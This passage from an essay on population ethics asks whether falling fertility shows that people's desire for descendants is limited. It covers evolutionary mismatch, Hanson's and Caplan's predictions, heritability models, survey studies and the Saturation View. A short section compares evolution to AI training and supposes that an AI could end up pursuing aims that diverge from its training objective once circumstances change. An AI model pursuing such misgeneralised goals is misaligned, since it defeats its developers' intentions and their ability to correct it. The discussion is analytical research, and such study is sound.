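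Marois and Lutz's finding means that supporters of the rebound can no longer rely on the cross-country pattern. The Swedish evidence does not restore that pattern, because richer people can have more children than their neighbours while the country's average falls. However, Marois and Lutz compare countries at one point in time, so their finding does not prove that development itself keeps lowering fertility.

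The original rebound would have been weak evidence for scale-seeking preferences anyway. It was a recovery from very low fertility towards replacement, which we would expect if people wanted two children but had found it hard to have them. For rising wealth to show that people want children without limit, fertility in the richest countries would have to pass two children per woman and keep climbing.

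Israel was the only OECD country with fertility above replacement in 2019, at 3.22 children per woman. People in a rich country can therefore have much larger families than people elsewhere in the developed world. But Israel's rate was 4.05 in 1960, when Israelis were far poorer, and several richer countries have less than half its present rate. Religion and a widely shared expectation of large families are more likely explanations for its high fertility than wealth.

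## Evolution, and whether people who want many children will come to predominate

Billionaires who have three children evidently don't want as many as they can support, even though traits that lead to more surviving descendants tend to spread. If small families are a side effect of conditions that evolution has not caught up with, people who want more children may gradually replace those who want few. Today's birth rates would then be weak evidence of what later generations will want.

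### Why people did not evolve to want as many descendants as possible

Natural selection acts on what people do, whatever their reasons. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex, sought status and looked after the children they had usually left descendants, even if they had never thought about how many children they wanted. A separate desire for many children would have changed their behaviour very little, so selection had little opportunity to strengthen it.

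Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes three explanations that evolutionary researchers give for low fertility. One is what biologists call a mismatch, or adaptive lag, in which a trait that worked in past conditions stops working when conditions change. On this account, contraception has separated sex from births, and two hundred years is too short for people to adapt. Colleran adds that there is almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this perspective, so the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

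Striving for status may now reduce births directly. Colleran reports a model by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd in which people compete for positions of prestige and have fewer children in order to get them. Far fewer people can become chief executive than can become parents. Those who succeed are also more visible than the average parent, so others copy how they live, including their small families.

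The evidence is against a rival explanation, that small families lead to more descendants because two well-educated children might produce more grandchildren than five poor ones. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found that the descendants of small families were better off but fewer in number. Colleran knows of no evidence that small families make up the difference in later generations.

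If small families had produced more descendants in the long run, parents of two could have been patiently pursuing a scale-seeking preference, and their choice would have been weaker evidence of satiation. Instead, having a small family makes their children more prosperous but leaves them with fewer descendants.

### The comparison with training AI

Writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use human evolution as an example of a process whose product does not share its "objective". Over many generations, the genes that left the most copies became common, yet this process produced a species that uses birth control. Developers train AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them towards better scores. By analogy, such a system may end up with aims that correlated with good scores during training but lead to different results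 once its circumstances change.

One reply is that humans have not strayed far from what selection favours. If we think of selection as favouring anything that lasts, and not only genes, humanity may be doing very well, since it could survive for a very long time and perhaps settle other star systems.

But this reply changes the standard. A gene spreads when it leaves more copies than its rivals, even if the whole population is heading for extinction. Survival is also useful for almost any purpose, so people can want humanity to survive for the sake of music and friendship without adopting the "objective" of natural selection.

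Both sides accept that modern people do not try to maximise their descendants. The comparison with AI requires only some gap between what selection favoured and what people want. The satiation argument also requires that people's desire for children has a limit, which does not follow from such a gap.

### Hanson's prediction

Human evolution has not stopped, so the mismatch may be temporary, as the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 in *Future Fertility*, on Overcoming Bias. He says our ancestors did not live through repeated long booms, so they never evolved to "breed like crazy" during one. Hanson suspects that modern wealth triggers instincts suited to some ancient situation in which having fewer children made sense, though he admits that we don't understand this well.

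Some groups still have large families. Hanson named the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, and observed that such groups were slowly growing as a share of the population. The more closely their children take after them, through genes or upbringing, the more these groups will dominate the future population.

Hanson expects that, over a thousand to a million years, a substantial share of the population will come to be inclined to double its numbers at least once a century. He assumes that enough people remain free to choose their family size, that they pay something near the real cost of their children, and that heritable differences between people stay about as large as they are now. His prediction does not depend on any particular group lasting, since a group may split up or blend into the rest of society.

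A population that doubles every century grows only 0.7 percent a year, but over 10,000 years it would multiply by 2^100, or about 10^30. Hanson thinks the economy cannot keep growing that fast, so income per person would fall until people could not afford more children.

His colleague Bryan Caplan accepted most of this in a reply on Econlib (2009), at least for biological humans, but presented it as less grim. Caplan wrote that growth has to stop eventually, but that this was just as true when there were 10,000 people, and population and income have risen together since then. A family that dislikes the trend can have fewer children and leave them land or shares, which gain value as the population grows. Its descendants would be a shrinking share of the population, but they wouldn't die out as long as they kept having enough children to replace themselves.

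Two of Caplan's readers found weak points in this plan. One expected the more numerous families to insist on sharing the wealth. The other pointed out that a group with a shrinking share of the population can keep its numbers steady only while the total population grows exponentially. The space people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so the population cannot grow exponentially forever.

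Caplan also questioned the word "subsistence". The average person in Hanson's future could afford to raise only two children, but might still enjoy wonderful art and entertainment, and anyone who went without a child could buy a great deal of both. On Caplan's reading, these people live as they do by choice, because they "care a lot more about kids than we do". If so, Hanson is predicting that people who prefer to spend spare resources on children will replace people who prefer to spend them on other things.

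In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that unguided competition might favour beings that reproduce well but lack much of what makes human life worthwhile. The danger would be greater with digital minds that can copy themselves. His remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-maker powerful enough to set rules for the whole world. A rule that held every family to the same number of children would also prevent selection for people who want more.

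### A small group that grows quickly

Hanson had thousands of years in mind, but a small group can overtake a large one much sooner. Suppose that a group makes up 1 percent of a country and grows by 3.5 percent a year, which doubles it about every twenty years, while the rest of the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. After t years, the ratio of the group to everyone else is

(1/99) × (1.035/0.995)^t

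The group would be as large as the rest of the population after about 117 years. In a country of 10 million, it would have grown from 100,000 to about 5.5 million, and the rest would have fallen from 9.9 million to the same number.

Now suppose that some of each generation leave the group when they reach adulthood and have families of ordinary size. Under the table's assumptions, a generation lasts 25 years, nobody joins from outside, and the group would grow by 3.5 percent a year if nobody left.

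| Share of each generation that leaves | Growth of the group per year | Years until it is half the population | Share of the population in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 117 | 100% |
| 15% | 2.8% | about 150 | 76% |
| 30% | 2.0% | about 280 | 52% |
| 40% | 1.4% | never | 36% |
| 60% | −0.2% | never | 4% |

If 40 percent leave, the group never becomes a majority, because the leavers keep adding to the rest of the population. But the group still grows by 1.4 percent a year, and in the long run so does the whole country, so a group can end a country's population decline while remaining a minority. The group shrinks only if more than about 58 percent leave.

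*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule for when a high-fertility group will shrink. If nobody joins the group, it shrinks when the average number of daughters per woman, times the share of children who keep the group's habits, is below 1. The whole population then eventually shrinks too.

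They also work out a case in which people do join the group that has large families. Women in that group have 1.2 daughters each on average, and women in the other group have 0.33. Of the first group's children, 80 percent stay in it, and 25 percent of the second group's children switch to it. In the long run, the total population still shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation. Women from large families would go on having more children than other women throughout this decline, so a link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes is not enough to show that a population will grow.

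The rule is much harder to meet for groups with moderately large families than for those with very large ones. At 1.2 daughters per woman, and with nobody joining, at least 83 percent of children have to stay in the group. At three daughters, or roughly six surviving children, just over a third have to stay.

### Whether high-fertility groups stay that way

The groups most often expected to keep growing are the Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. Colleran cites Old Order Anabaptists, the tradition to which the Amish belong, as a prime example of people who maintain high fertility within a low-fertility society. She attributes this to their isolation. In most modern societies, a young woman encounters many ideas of family life besides her mother's at school and work, whereas in a closed community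 she hears much the same idea from everyone.

Isolation is easier for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population than for one that makes up 40 percent. A small community can rely on outsiders to run the hospitals and universities, but a large one has to supply many of the doctors and engineers itself, and their training brings in outside ideas and delays marriage. So we can't safely assume that the Amish or the Haredim will keep growing at their present rate until they are a majority. More people may leave as these groups grow, or those who stay may have smaller families.

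Families have shrunk in most other places where large ones were once common. Arenberg and colleagues studied 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two of them. In India, they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. The number fell in every group, including those with the highest fertility.

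Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

These averages do not rule out Hanson's prediction, which requires only one small exception. A group making up 1 percent of a region or religion could keep having large families while the overall average fell. But the figures show that a group's having many children today is weak evidence that its grandchildren will too.

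### The heritability of family size

Selection can also act on differences between ordinary families. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) estimates how much this could raise birth rates. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. For the number of children people have, most estimates in modern societies are between 0.2 and 0.4.

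The heritability of family size seems to have been close to zero before the demographic transition. Among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, it rose from about zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the transition. Collins and Page suggest that changes such as better contraception allowed genetic differences to influence family size. This fits the account of mismatch, since a strong wish for children made little difference when nearly everyone who married had many, and it makes more difference now. An American study they cite found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about children.

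Their projection rests on a simple equation for the change in fertility per generation:

change = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is the heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family that a child comes from. θ is larger than f because large families contribute more children. In Gelman's example of families with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children, f was 2 and θ was 3. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ − f is always 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation once a country has completed the transition.

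Collins and Page added heritable fertility to the UN's 2017 projections. In their model, European fertility at the end of the century is 2.46 children per woman instead of 1.83, and North American fertility is 2.67 instead of 1.85. The world average is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Recent birth rates have made the 2017 projections look too high, so the differences are more informative than the totals.

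The Poisson distribution may also overstate how much family size varies. With an average of 1.9 children, it implies that about one person in eight has four or more, but fewer than 7 percent of the Swedes in Kolk's registers did. If instead 15 percent of people have no children, 15 percent have one, 45 percent have two, 20 percent have three and 5 percent have four, the same equation gives a smaller rise, about 0.18 children per generation, because fewer people have large families.

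Other changes can easily outweigh a rise of either size. By the UN's figures, the world's total fertility rate fell by about one child per woman in roughly one generation, between 1990 and 2024. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new shocks or ways of life will lower fertility.

Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that the rise in fertility then visible in developed countries was the start of a broad increase towards above-replacement levels. The rise did not last, so the forecast was wrong or at least premature. Selection may still have been pushing birth rates up, but too weakly to show.

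Researchers also disagree about whether the link between parents' and children's family sizes is getting stronger. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, describe it as substantial and growing. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, a study of France, found that the link persists but was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of rich countries found a stable or rising link, which may reflect their smaller samples and different methods. If the French result holds elsewhere, upbringing is becoming a weaker influence on whether people have large families.

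### A steady supply of new ways to live

Culture can keep fertility low even while selection pushes it up. Kolk and colleagues built a model in which people inherit preferences from their parents but learn about possible ways of life from everyone around them. At the start, most people would prefer a way of life with few children but have never seen one. When someone introduces one, it spreads quickly and fertility drops.

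In the simplest version of the argument, the fall in fertility is temporary. Some people go on having large families even though they know they could have smaller ones. Most of their children share that preference, and after enough generations people who have it make up nearly the whole population.

The outcome changes if new ways of life keep appearing. Someone whose parents were not drawn to a city career may still be drawn to long-distance travel or an absorbing online world. Each new way of life draws people away from having large families before selection has finished spreading resistance to the previous one. According to Colleran's account of the model, low fertility lasts only if such innovation continues at a high rate.

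*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list of ways in which Hanson could be wrong, includes a similar idea called "selfish memes", where a meme is any idea or habit that people copy from each other. Memes that lead people to spend their time promoting them instead of raising children may keep spreading faster than genes for resisting them. Hanson replied that raising children can be a good way to spread ideas. That is true of a religion that parents teach at home, but less true of a career or hobby that people mostly pick up from friends.

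Collins and Page give a reason to doubt that new developments can keep lowering birth rates indefinitely. People who still have large families in a rich country do so despite the availability of careers, reliable contraception and plenty of entertainment. Lowering their birth rate would probably take something that appeals to them in a new way, rather than a better version of what they have already turned down.

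Hanson later became less sure of a quick recovery. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, he is suspicious of the claim that selection will reverse population decline now, because it did not do so during the centuries when ancient Greece and Rome declined, nor did it reverse the fall in fertility of the past few centuries. Lionel Page answered that those who expect a long decline still have to explain how culture can keep overcoming an effect that builds up every generation.

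The ancient cases are a poor test if Collins and Page are right about contraception. When couples had little control over births, differences in how many children they wanted had little effect on how many they had, so selection on those wishes must have been weak. Modern couples have far more control, so the last hundred years or so are a better test, but they cover only a few generations.

### Larger families and unlimited wishes

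Larger families in the future would not necessarily mean scale-seeking preferences. A couple who want exactly six children are as satiable as a couple who want exactly two. People can also have many children without wanting a large number, because their religion discourages contraception or because they care little about careers. One contributor to *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* suggests that if entertainment competes with children, people will evolve to be "less entertainable". Selection can favour any of these traits, since they all raise the number of births.

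Scale-seeking preferences have an evolutionary advantage when resources are plentiful. Suppose two families each inherit enough to raise twenty children. One wants exactly six and stops there, while the other has as many as it can. If their children take after them, the second family's descendants will soon far outnumber the first's. A long period of plenty therefore favours people who keep wanting more children, even though families have shrunk as wealth has grown over the past two centuries.

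People who want many children would probably take a long time to predominate if the change depended on genes. Even at the pace Collins and Page assume, average fertility would take about 15 generations, or 440 years, to rise from 1.6 to 6, and it could reach 6 without anyone wanting children without limit. A religious group could become numerous within a century or two, but its members might stop having large families before then. Genetic engineering could also overtake selection entirely, as another of Caplan's readers expected, by letting parents choose their children's traits.

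Falling fertility can therefore be good evidence that most people alive today want only a limited number of descendants, without showing much about which preferences will last. Small families would persist through thousands of years of abundance only if new attractions kept drawing people away from parenthood, or if people agreed on limits that applied even to those who wanted more children. Otherwise, each generation would come disproportionately from the parents who wanted the most children.

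## Wanting more children and wanting more people to exist

Someone can coherently want two children and a vast civilisation, or ten children and an otherwise almost empty planet. Small families are therefore evidence against a wish for a vast civilisation only if people who want few children also want few people to exist.

### Why the two wishes can differ

Small differences in family size can greatly change a population over several generations. Suppose 98 percent of girls survive to childbearing age. If every woman has exactly two children, the population falls by about 36 percent in ten generations. If every woman has exactly three, it grows to about 37 times its original size. Parents in both populations have satiable preferences, since they stop at a fixed number, and none of them chose the resulting population size. A couple discussing a third child think about sleep, bedrooms and money,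 and their decision adds at most one person to a world population of more than eight billion.

Parents also pay most of the cost of a child, while many of the benefits of a larger population go to other people. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives scientific research as an example. More people make more discoveries, which everyone can use.

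Suppose that a child costs its parents $300,000 and eventually benefits each of 340 million Americans by a tenth of a cent. The benefits total $340,000, more than the cost, but the parents together receive only a fifth of a cent. They could sensibly vote for a tax that helped everyone have more children and still stop at two themselves. If an extra person slightly harms others, through crowding or pollution, people who think the world is too full can likewise have five children, because they bear almost none of the harm themselves.

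Loving one's children is also different from wanting a large population. A mother would not exchange her daughter for two other children, however happy, even though the exchange would leave one more person in the world. Couples who adopt raise a child without adding anyone to the population. Few men donate sperm unpaid, although donors add people to the population without having to raise them.

The two wishes are somewhat connected, however. Gallup linked the sudden fall in Americans' ideal family size around 1970 partly to alarm about overpopulation. If that is right, people's views about the size of the human population can change how many children they consider ideal, at least when they believe that a large population does harm.

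### Whether extra happy people make the world better

Many philosophers in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, have assumed that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If most people agreed, they would not wish for a larger humanity, however many children they wanted themselves.

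Most people seem to think that adding a happy person makes the world better. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants rated how the world would change if it gained one extremely happy person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06, above the midpoint of 4. The average for adding an extremely unhappy person was 3.08, so participants thought the happy person would improve the world about as much as the unhappy person would worsen it.

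In a 2019 study, the economist Dean Spears, a co-author of *With a Whimper*, asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. According to Caviola and colleagues, nearly 75 percent thought that whether the child would suffer and whether the child would be happy both mattered to the decision. Only 15 percent thought that the suffering mattered but the happiness didn't.

People see less value in adding a happy person as the population grows. In a second experiment with 369 people, adding an extremely happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, while adding one to a world of 10 billion scored 4.74. The preference may weaken without disappearing, but Caviola and colleagues offer another explanation. The 10 billion existing people had neutral lives, so adding one happy person hardly changed the average happiness, whereas in the empty world that person's happiness was the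 average.

A third experiment removed this complication by making everyone equally happy. Participants compared two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Both had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation. On a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilisation, the average was 5.12 for 10,000 people against 1,000, and 4.33 for 10 million against 1 million. For 10 billion against 1 billion it was 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller one. The median answer to an open question about the ideal size was 1.5 million people, less than 0.02% of the present world population.

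Someone with a scale-seeking preference for people would have chosen the larger civilisation every time. But participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The answers about billions had a standard deviation of about 2, which is possible only if some participants answered 6 or 7. Several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, even though the instructions ruled it out. The instructions did not rule out other human populations elsewhere, so some participants may have been choosing the size of one society rather than of all humanity.

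Caviola and colleagues also tested how much happiness people would give up for a larger population. They compared 1,000 people at +100, the best life imaginable, with larger, less happy populations. They told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to reflect. In the table, scores above 4 favour the larger population.

| Larger population | First reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
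| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People favoured a hundredfold increase in population when it reduced each person's happiness by a tenth, but not when it halved each person's happiness. With happiness halved, further increases in population hardly mattered. Going from 100,000 people to a billion raised the score by less than 0.3, and the average participant still leaned towards the population of 1,000, although the billion people had 500,000 times as much happiness in total.

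Earlier questionnaires had similar results. In *Making people happy or making happy people*, Spears (2017) found that many participants could prefer a larger population of good lives if it left the average person little or no worse off. In one of his studies, 46 percent ranked a population of "many more" than 10 billion excellent lives above one of 10 billion, but only 35 percent did so when the lives were good rather than excellent. Here too, some participants said they were worried about overpopulation.

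These answers may partly reflect how hard it is to picture large numbers. In an experiment that Caviola and colleagues cite, people would pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The same difficulty could explain why a billion people scored hardly better than 100,000. It explains the third experiment less well. People who can't picture large numbers should treat one tenfold increase much like another, but these participants went from favouring the larger civilisation to slightly favouring the smaller.

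One of the researchers warns in *The psychology of population ethics* that most participants had never thought about such questions, that their answers were often inconsistent and depended on wording, and that they tended to revise them after more careful reasoning. The participants were also all American. David Reinstein, writing for The Unjournal, which commissioned two expert evaluations of the work, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone draws confident conclusions about people in general. The results are good enough to reject the idea that people don't care whether happy people exist, but they are a poor basis for estimating how large a human population people would want.

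### The total view and the missing Americans

On the total view, a population with more total wellbeing is better. If twice the resources can support twice as many equally happy people, they can produce twice the value, so value is linear in resources. Adding happy people makes the population better no matter how large it already is.

Ordinary hopes for the future are far more modest than a view on which value grows in proportion to resources. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free and at peace. But humanity could still affect about 20 billion galaxies. On the proportional view, even an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

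Forethought applies the total view to family size. American fertility fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. If it had stayed at four or more, the United States would now have over a billion people instead of about 340 million. Hundreds of millions more people would be enjoying life in a rich democracy, and the rest of the world would benefit from their research. The population would be this large because four children per woman is far above replacement. If 90 percent of girls survive to have children, each generation is about 1.76 times as large as the last, and the population grows about 17-fold in five generations.

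On the total view, the fall in family size was therefore an enormous loss, but hardly anyone feels it as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it is "not at all morally intuitive to people today" that a society would be better with more people. Part of the reason may be that, as Forethought observes, people who don't exist can't complain about it. They also leave no one to mourn them, unlike the victims of a famine.

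The lack of any sense of loss shows that most people do not think like total utilitarians, but it doesn't show that they are right. People who grew up in small families, among other small families, are not neutral judges of whether having small families was a moral mistake. Forethought makes the same point about moral progress in general, arguing that recent history shaped our values and so, unsurprisingly, looks to us like improvement.

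A defender of the total view can also start from what the survey participants accepted. If adding one happy person to a world of a million is good, it is hard to explain why adding one to a world of ten billion should be less good, since the life is worth just as much to the person living it.

The best-known objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at a wellbeing of +100 have a total of one trillion. A little over a trillion people at +1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a larger total, so the total view ranks their world higher. Most people find this very hard to believe.

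The American example is also less clear-cut than it looks, even on the total view. Forethought calls the loss only "arguably" enormous, and that depends on the extra people living well without making others much worse off. Forethought's list of moral setbacks includes factory farming, and a billion Americans with present eating habits would eat about three times as much meat as Americans do now. If farm animals' suffering counts, the extra people might even have lowered total wellbeing.

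### Views that limit how good the future can be

On a bounded view, the value of the future cannot exceed some fixed amount. Suppose the value of a happy population is N/(N + 1), where N is its size in tens of billions. Ten billion people then have a value of 0.5, a hundred billion 0.91 and a trillion 0.99. Growth always adds value, but eventually very little, and one solar system could hold enough people to achieve most of the value possible.

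Bounded views also avoid some extreme gambles. Someone who holds a linear view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite this as one reason people have for treating value as bounded.

The survey answers look more like a bounded view than the total view, but they don't quite fit a bounded view either. Under the formula above, ten billion happy people are always better than one billion, but the average participant slightly preferred one billion.

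If the limit covers all lives in the universe, and there are many civilisations elsewhere, the view becomes almost linear in practice. Suppose that ten trillion happy aliens already exist. By the same formula, a humanity of a hundred billion then adds 9.9 times as much value as a humanity of ten billion, compared with only 1.8 times as much without the aliens. This is because humanity would make up a small part of the total, and a curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such civilisations very likely if the universe is as big as leading theories imply.

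The limit could apply only to the difference humanity makes. Such a view stays bounded in practice if the limit is low enough, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find other problems with it. Suppose good and bad things each have their own limit, and one common-sense utopia is halfway to the limit for good things. A civilisation spread across billions of galaxies could be almost perfect and still contain a solar system's worth of misery. That misery would cancel half the greatest value the future could have, and no amount of extra happiness could make up for it. Someone with this view might want humanity to stay small, because further growth would add almost no good and create more chances for suffering.

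### The Saturation View

William MacAskill has proposed a principled reason why adding more lives might matter less and less. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), his draft of a theory he is developing with Christian Tarsney, begins by comparing two worlds. One contains a vast number of people leading excellent lives of very different kinds, and the other contains the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in the first. The world of copies has higher total and average wellbeing, but MacAskill finds it worse. If digital minds are possible, a civilisation could face this choice, because it could find the happiest mind its resources allow and copy it endlessly.

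He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and happier experiences add more light. Light adds less brightness to an area that is already bright, and no area can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

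A toy version in the draft uses a three-by-three grid of squares. A good life in the middle of one side spreads its wellbeing equally over six squares, its own and the five around it. A square that receives an amount x has a brightness of x/(x + 1). One life with a wellbeing of 6 therefore gives each of the six squares a brightness of 0.5, for a total value of 3. An identical second life adds 1, and a third adds 0.5. If the second life is instead in the middle of the opposite side, it adds 2. Copies of the first life can never bring the total above 6, but a full range of lives can approach 9.

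This view avoids extreme gambles because it sets an upper limit on value. It can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because MacAskill stipulates that barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the wheel. He admits that he makes this assumption partly to get the result he wants, but he also argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, do not come in barely good forms.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from copies to variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. Every copy has the best life available, so most people in the varied world have worse lives than they could have had. He is in effect asking what makes the varied world better if nobody gains.

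In a follow-up also called *The Saturation View*, MacAskill gives two replies. The first is that the same objection would rule out any value beyond people's wellbeing, such as the value of art or the natural environment. The second compares a world to a single life. Most people would not choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they never got bored, and would not worry that their other moments were slightly less good. If the boundaries between people do not matter fundamentally, as utilitarians often hold, a varied world can be better for the same reason.

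The first reply shows that Thornley's objection applies well beyond this view, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only wellbeing matters. The second depends heavily on comparing ethics to planning one's own life. A person who passes up a repeat of the best moment gets the benefit of the variety later, but a person with the less good life has no other life in which to enjoy it. MacAskill accepts the comparison, but many people think the separateness of persons makes ethics different from planning one's own life.

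Even if the Saturation View is correct, it gives little support to people who see no loss in the missing Americans. Diminishing returns apply to lives or experiences that closely resemble each other, and in the full theory they set in slowly. A second identical life adds almost as much as the first, and additional lives add little only when there are already many near-duplicates. Hundreds of millions of different people would presumably add a great deal. MacAskill also points out that even a future of joyful and varied human lives could achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if it left out kinds of minds very unlike ours. The view therefore favours a very large population, as long as it is varied enough.

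### Other things people may want without limit

People who have as many children as they want may still want other things without limit. Forethought lists several possibilities. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, build more and more shrines to themselves, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. These wishes are all coherent, and someone with two children could have any of them.

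The wish for longer life is probably the most widely shared scale-seeking preference. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey of 198 British people who chose between possible future worlds. When the options were 2 million people living 100 years and 64 million living 75, 69 percent chose the smaller population, although the larger one would live 24 times as many years in total. But the preference for longer lives over more lives began to reverse at about 150 years. This suggests that even the wish for longer life weakens at long lifespans, though the participants were judging whole societies and may want more years for themselves.

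Nobody can yet copy a person, so there is no direct evidence about how many copies people would want. The rarity of unpaid sperm donors may be a poor guide, since a copy with one's own memories might matter more than a biological child. MacAskill's point about repeating the best moment may be a better guide. If people would not want the same experience over and over in one life, they may see little point in a thousand copies having it at once.

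The desire for status is harder to satisfy, because status depends on what others have. A ruler might be content with one monument if his neighbour has none, but if each wants the larger monument, neither has a reason to stop. This kind of competition can use up any amount of land, materials or energy, even when both rulers would be just as happy if each used a hundredth as much.

A wish of this kind could be too weak to notice today and still take up nearly all of someone's resources later. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is ln c + x/10,000, where c is ordinary consumption and x is spending on monuments, both measured in multiples of the person's present wealth. An extra unit of consumption adds about 1/c, while an extra unit of spending on monuments adds 1/10,000, so the person spends nothing on monuments until c reaches 10,000. All wealth beyond that goes on monuments. With a million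 times the present wealth, consumption is still 10,000, and monuments take the other 99 percent.

Even a billionaire with this wish would not yet have built anything, because the average American billionaire has only about 7,900 times what a typical lottery winner earns in a working life. The calculation is the same whether x is spending on the existence of happy strangers or on more descendants of one's own. Small families at every level of wealth so far therefore cannot rule out a very weak scale-seeking wish for descendants. They are not evidence for one either, since anyone can suppose a wish too weak to have shown itself.

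Forethought uses similar reasoning about altruism. Self-interested desires usually fade quickly as people get richer, while the desire to help others may fade slowly or not at all, so extremely rich people might end up spending almost everything on others. Billionaires' current giving is weak evidence against this hope. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return. Forethought concludes that extremely rich people would spend mainly on whichever desires fade most slowly, which could as easily be desires for shrines as for happy people.

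## What AI aligned with these preferences would do about population

An aligned AI could lead to a shrinking number of contented families or to galaxies full of people, depending on whose wishes it serves and how it combines them. It might help each person have the family they want, or broker a bargain between people who want different things from the universe. Or many AI systems might each work for one owner, with nobody able to set limits for all of them.

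What an AI would do about population also depends on whether it follows people's present wishes or the wishes they would have after long reflection. People might want a much larger humanity after such reflection, but Forethought doubts that many would act on the results. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that long ethical reflection would leave them no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy the present. An AI that followed people's present wishes might therefore keep humanity small.

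### Everyone gets the family he or she wants

Suppose AI gives all 8 billion people the families they want, and the replacement level is 2.1 children per woman. If women want 1.5 children on average, each generation is 71 percent as large as the one before, and after ten generations, or about 300 years, the population is about 300 million. If women want 3 children, each generation is 43 percent larger than the last, and the population reaches about 280 billion in the same period.

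Parents who stop at three children have satiable preferences, but the population still grows without limit, because each child grows up to want three more. The AI would eventually have to refuse someone a third child. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that the stars within humanity's reach could support roughly 10^35 biological human lives before the universe runs down. At three children per woman, total births would pass that figure after about 160 generations, or less than 5,000 years. Space would run out long before then, because ships slower than light could travel less than 5,000 light years in that time.

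If an AI granted everyone's wish for 1.5 children, fewer than one person would be left after about 68 generations, or 2,000 years. Most of those couples presumably did not want humanity to die out, so an AI that served only their wishes about their own families would have missed something they cared about.

If people had the families they wanted, fertility in rich countries would probably be close to replacement, but surveys are too imprecise to show whether we would face a shrinking or a growing population. A worldwide average of 1.9 children per woman would leave 2.9 billion people after ten generations, while 2.3 would produce 20 billion. Changing the wording of a survey question can easily shift the average answer by 0.4 children.

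These calculations assume that people keep dying. Bostrom and his co-authors think that advanced AI could plausibly free people from ageing, in which case even small families would add to the total. At 1.5 children per couple, a first generation of 8 billion would have 6 billion children, 4.5 billion grandchildren and so on. The total population would approach a limit of 32 billion, four times the first generation.

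| Children per couple | Population after ten generations, with ordinary deaths | Population after ten generations, if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 billion | 31 billion |
| 2 | 4.9 billion | 88 billion |
| 3 | 280 billion | 1,400 billion |

The last column is somewhat too high, because it treats everyone alive today as if they had not yet had children. Two children per couple adds another 8 billion people every generation. That growth never stops, but the universe could accommodate it for a very long time. After a billion years there would be about 270 quadrillion people, still fewer than the 10^18 to 10^20 stars that Bostrom and colleagues count as reachable.

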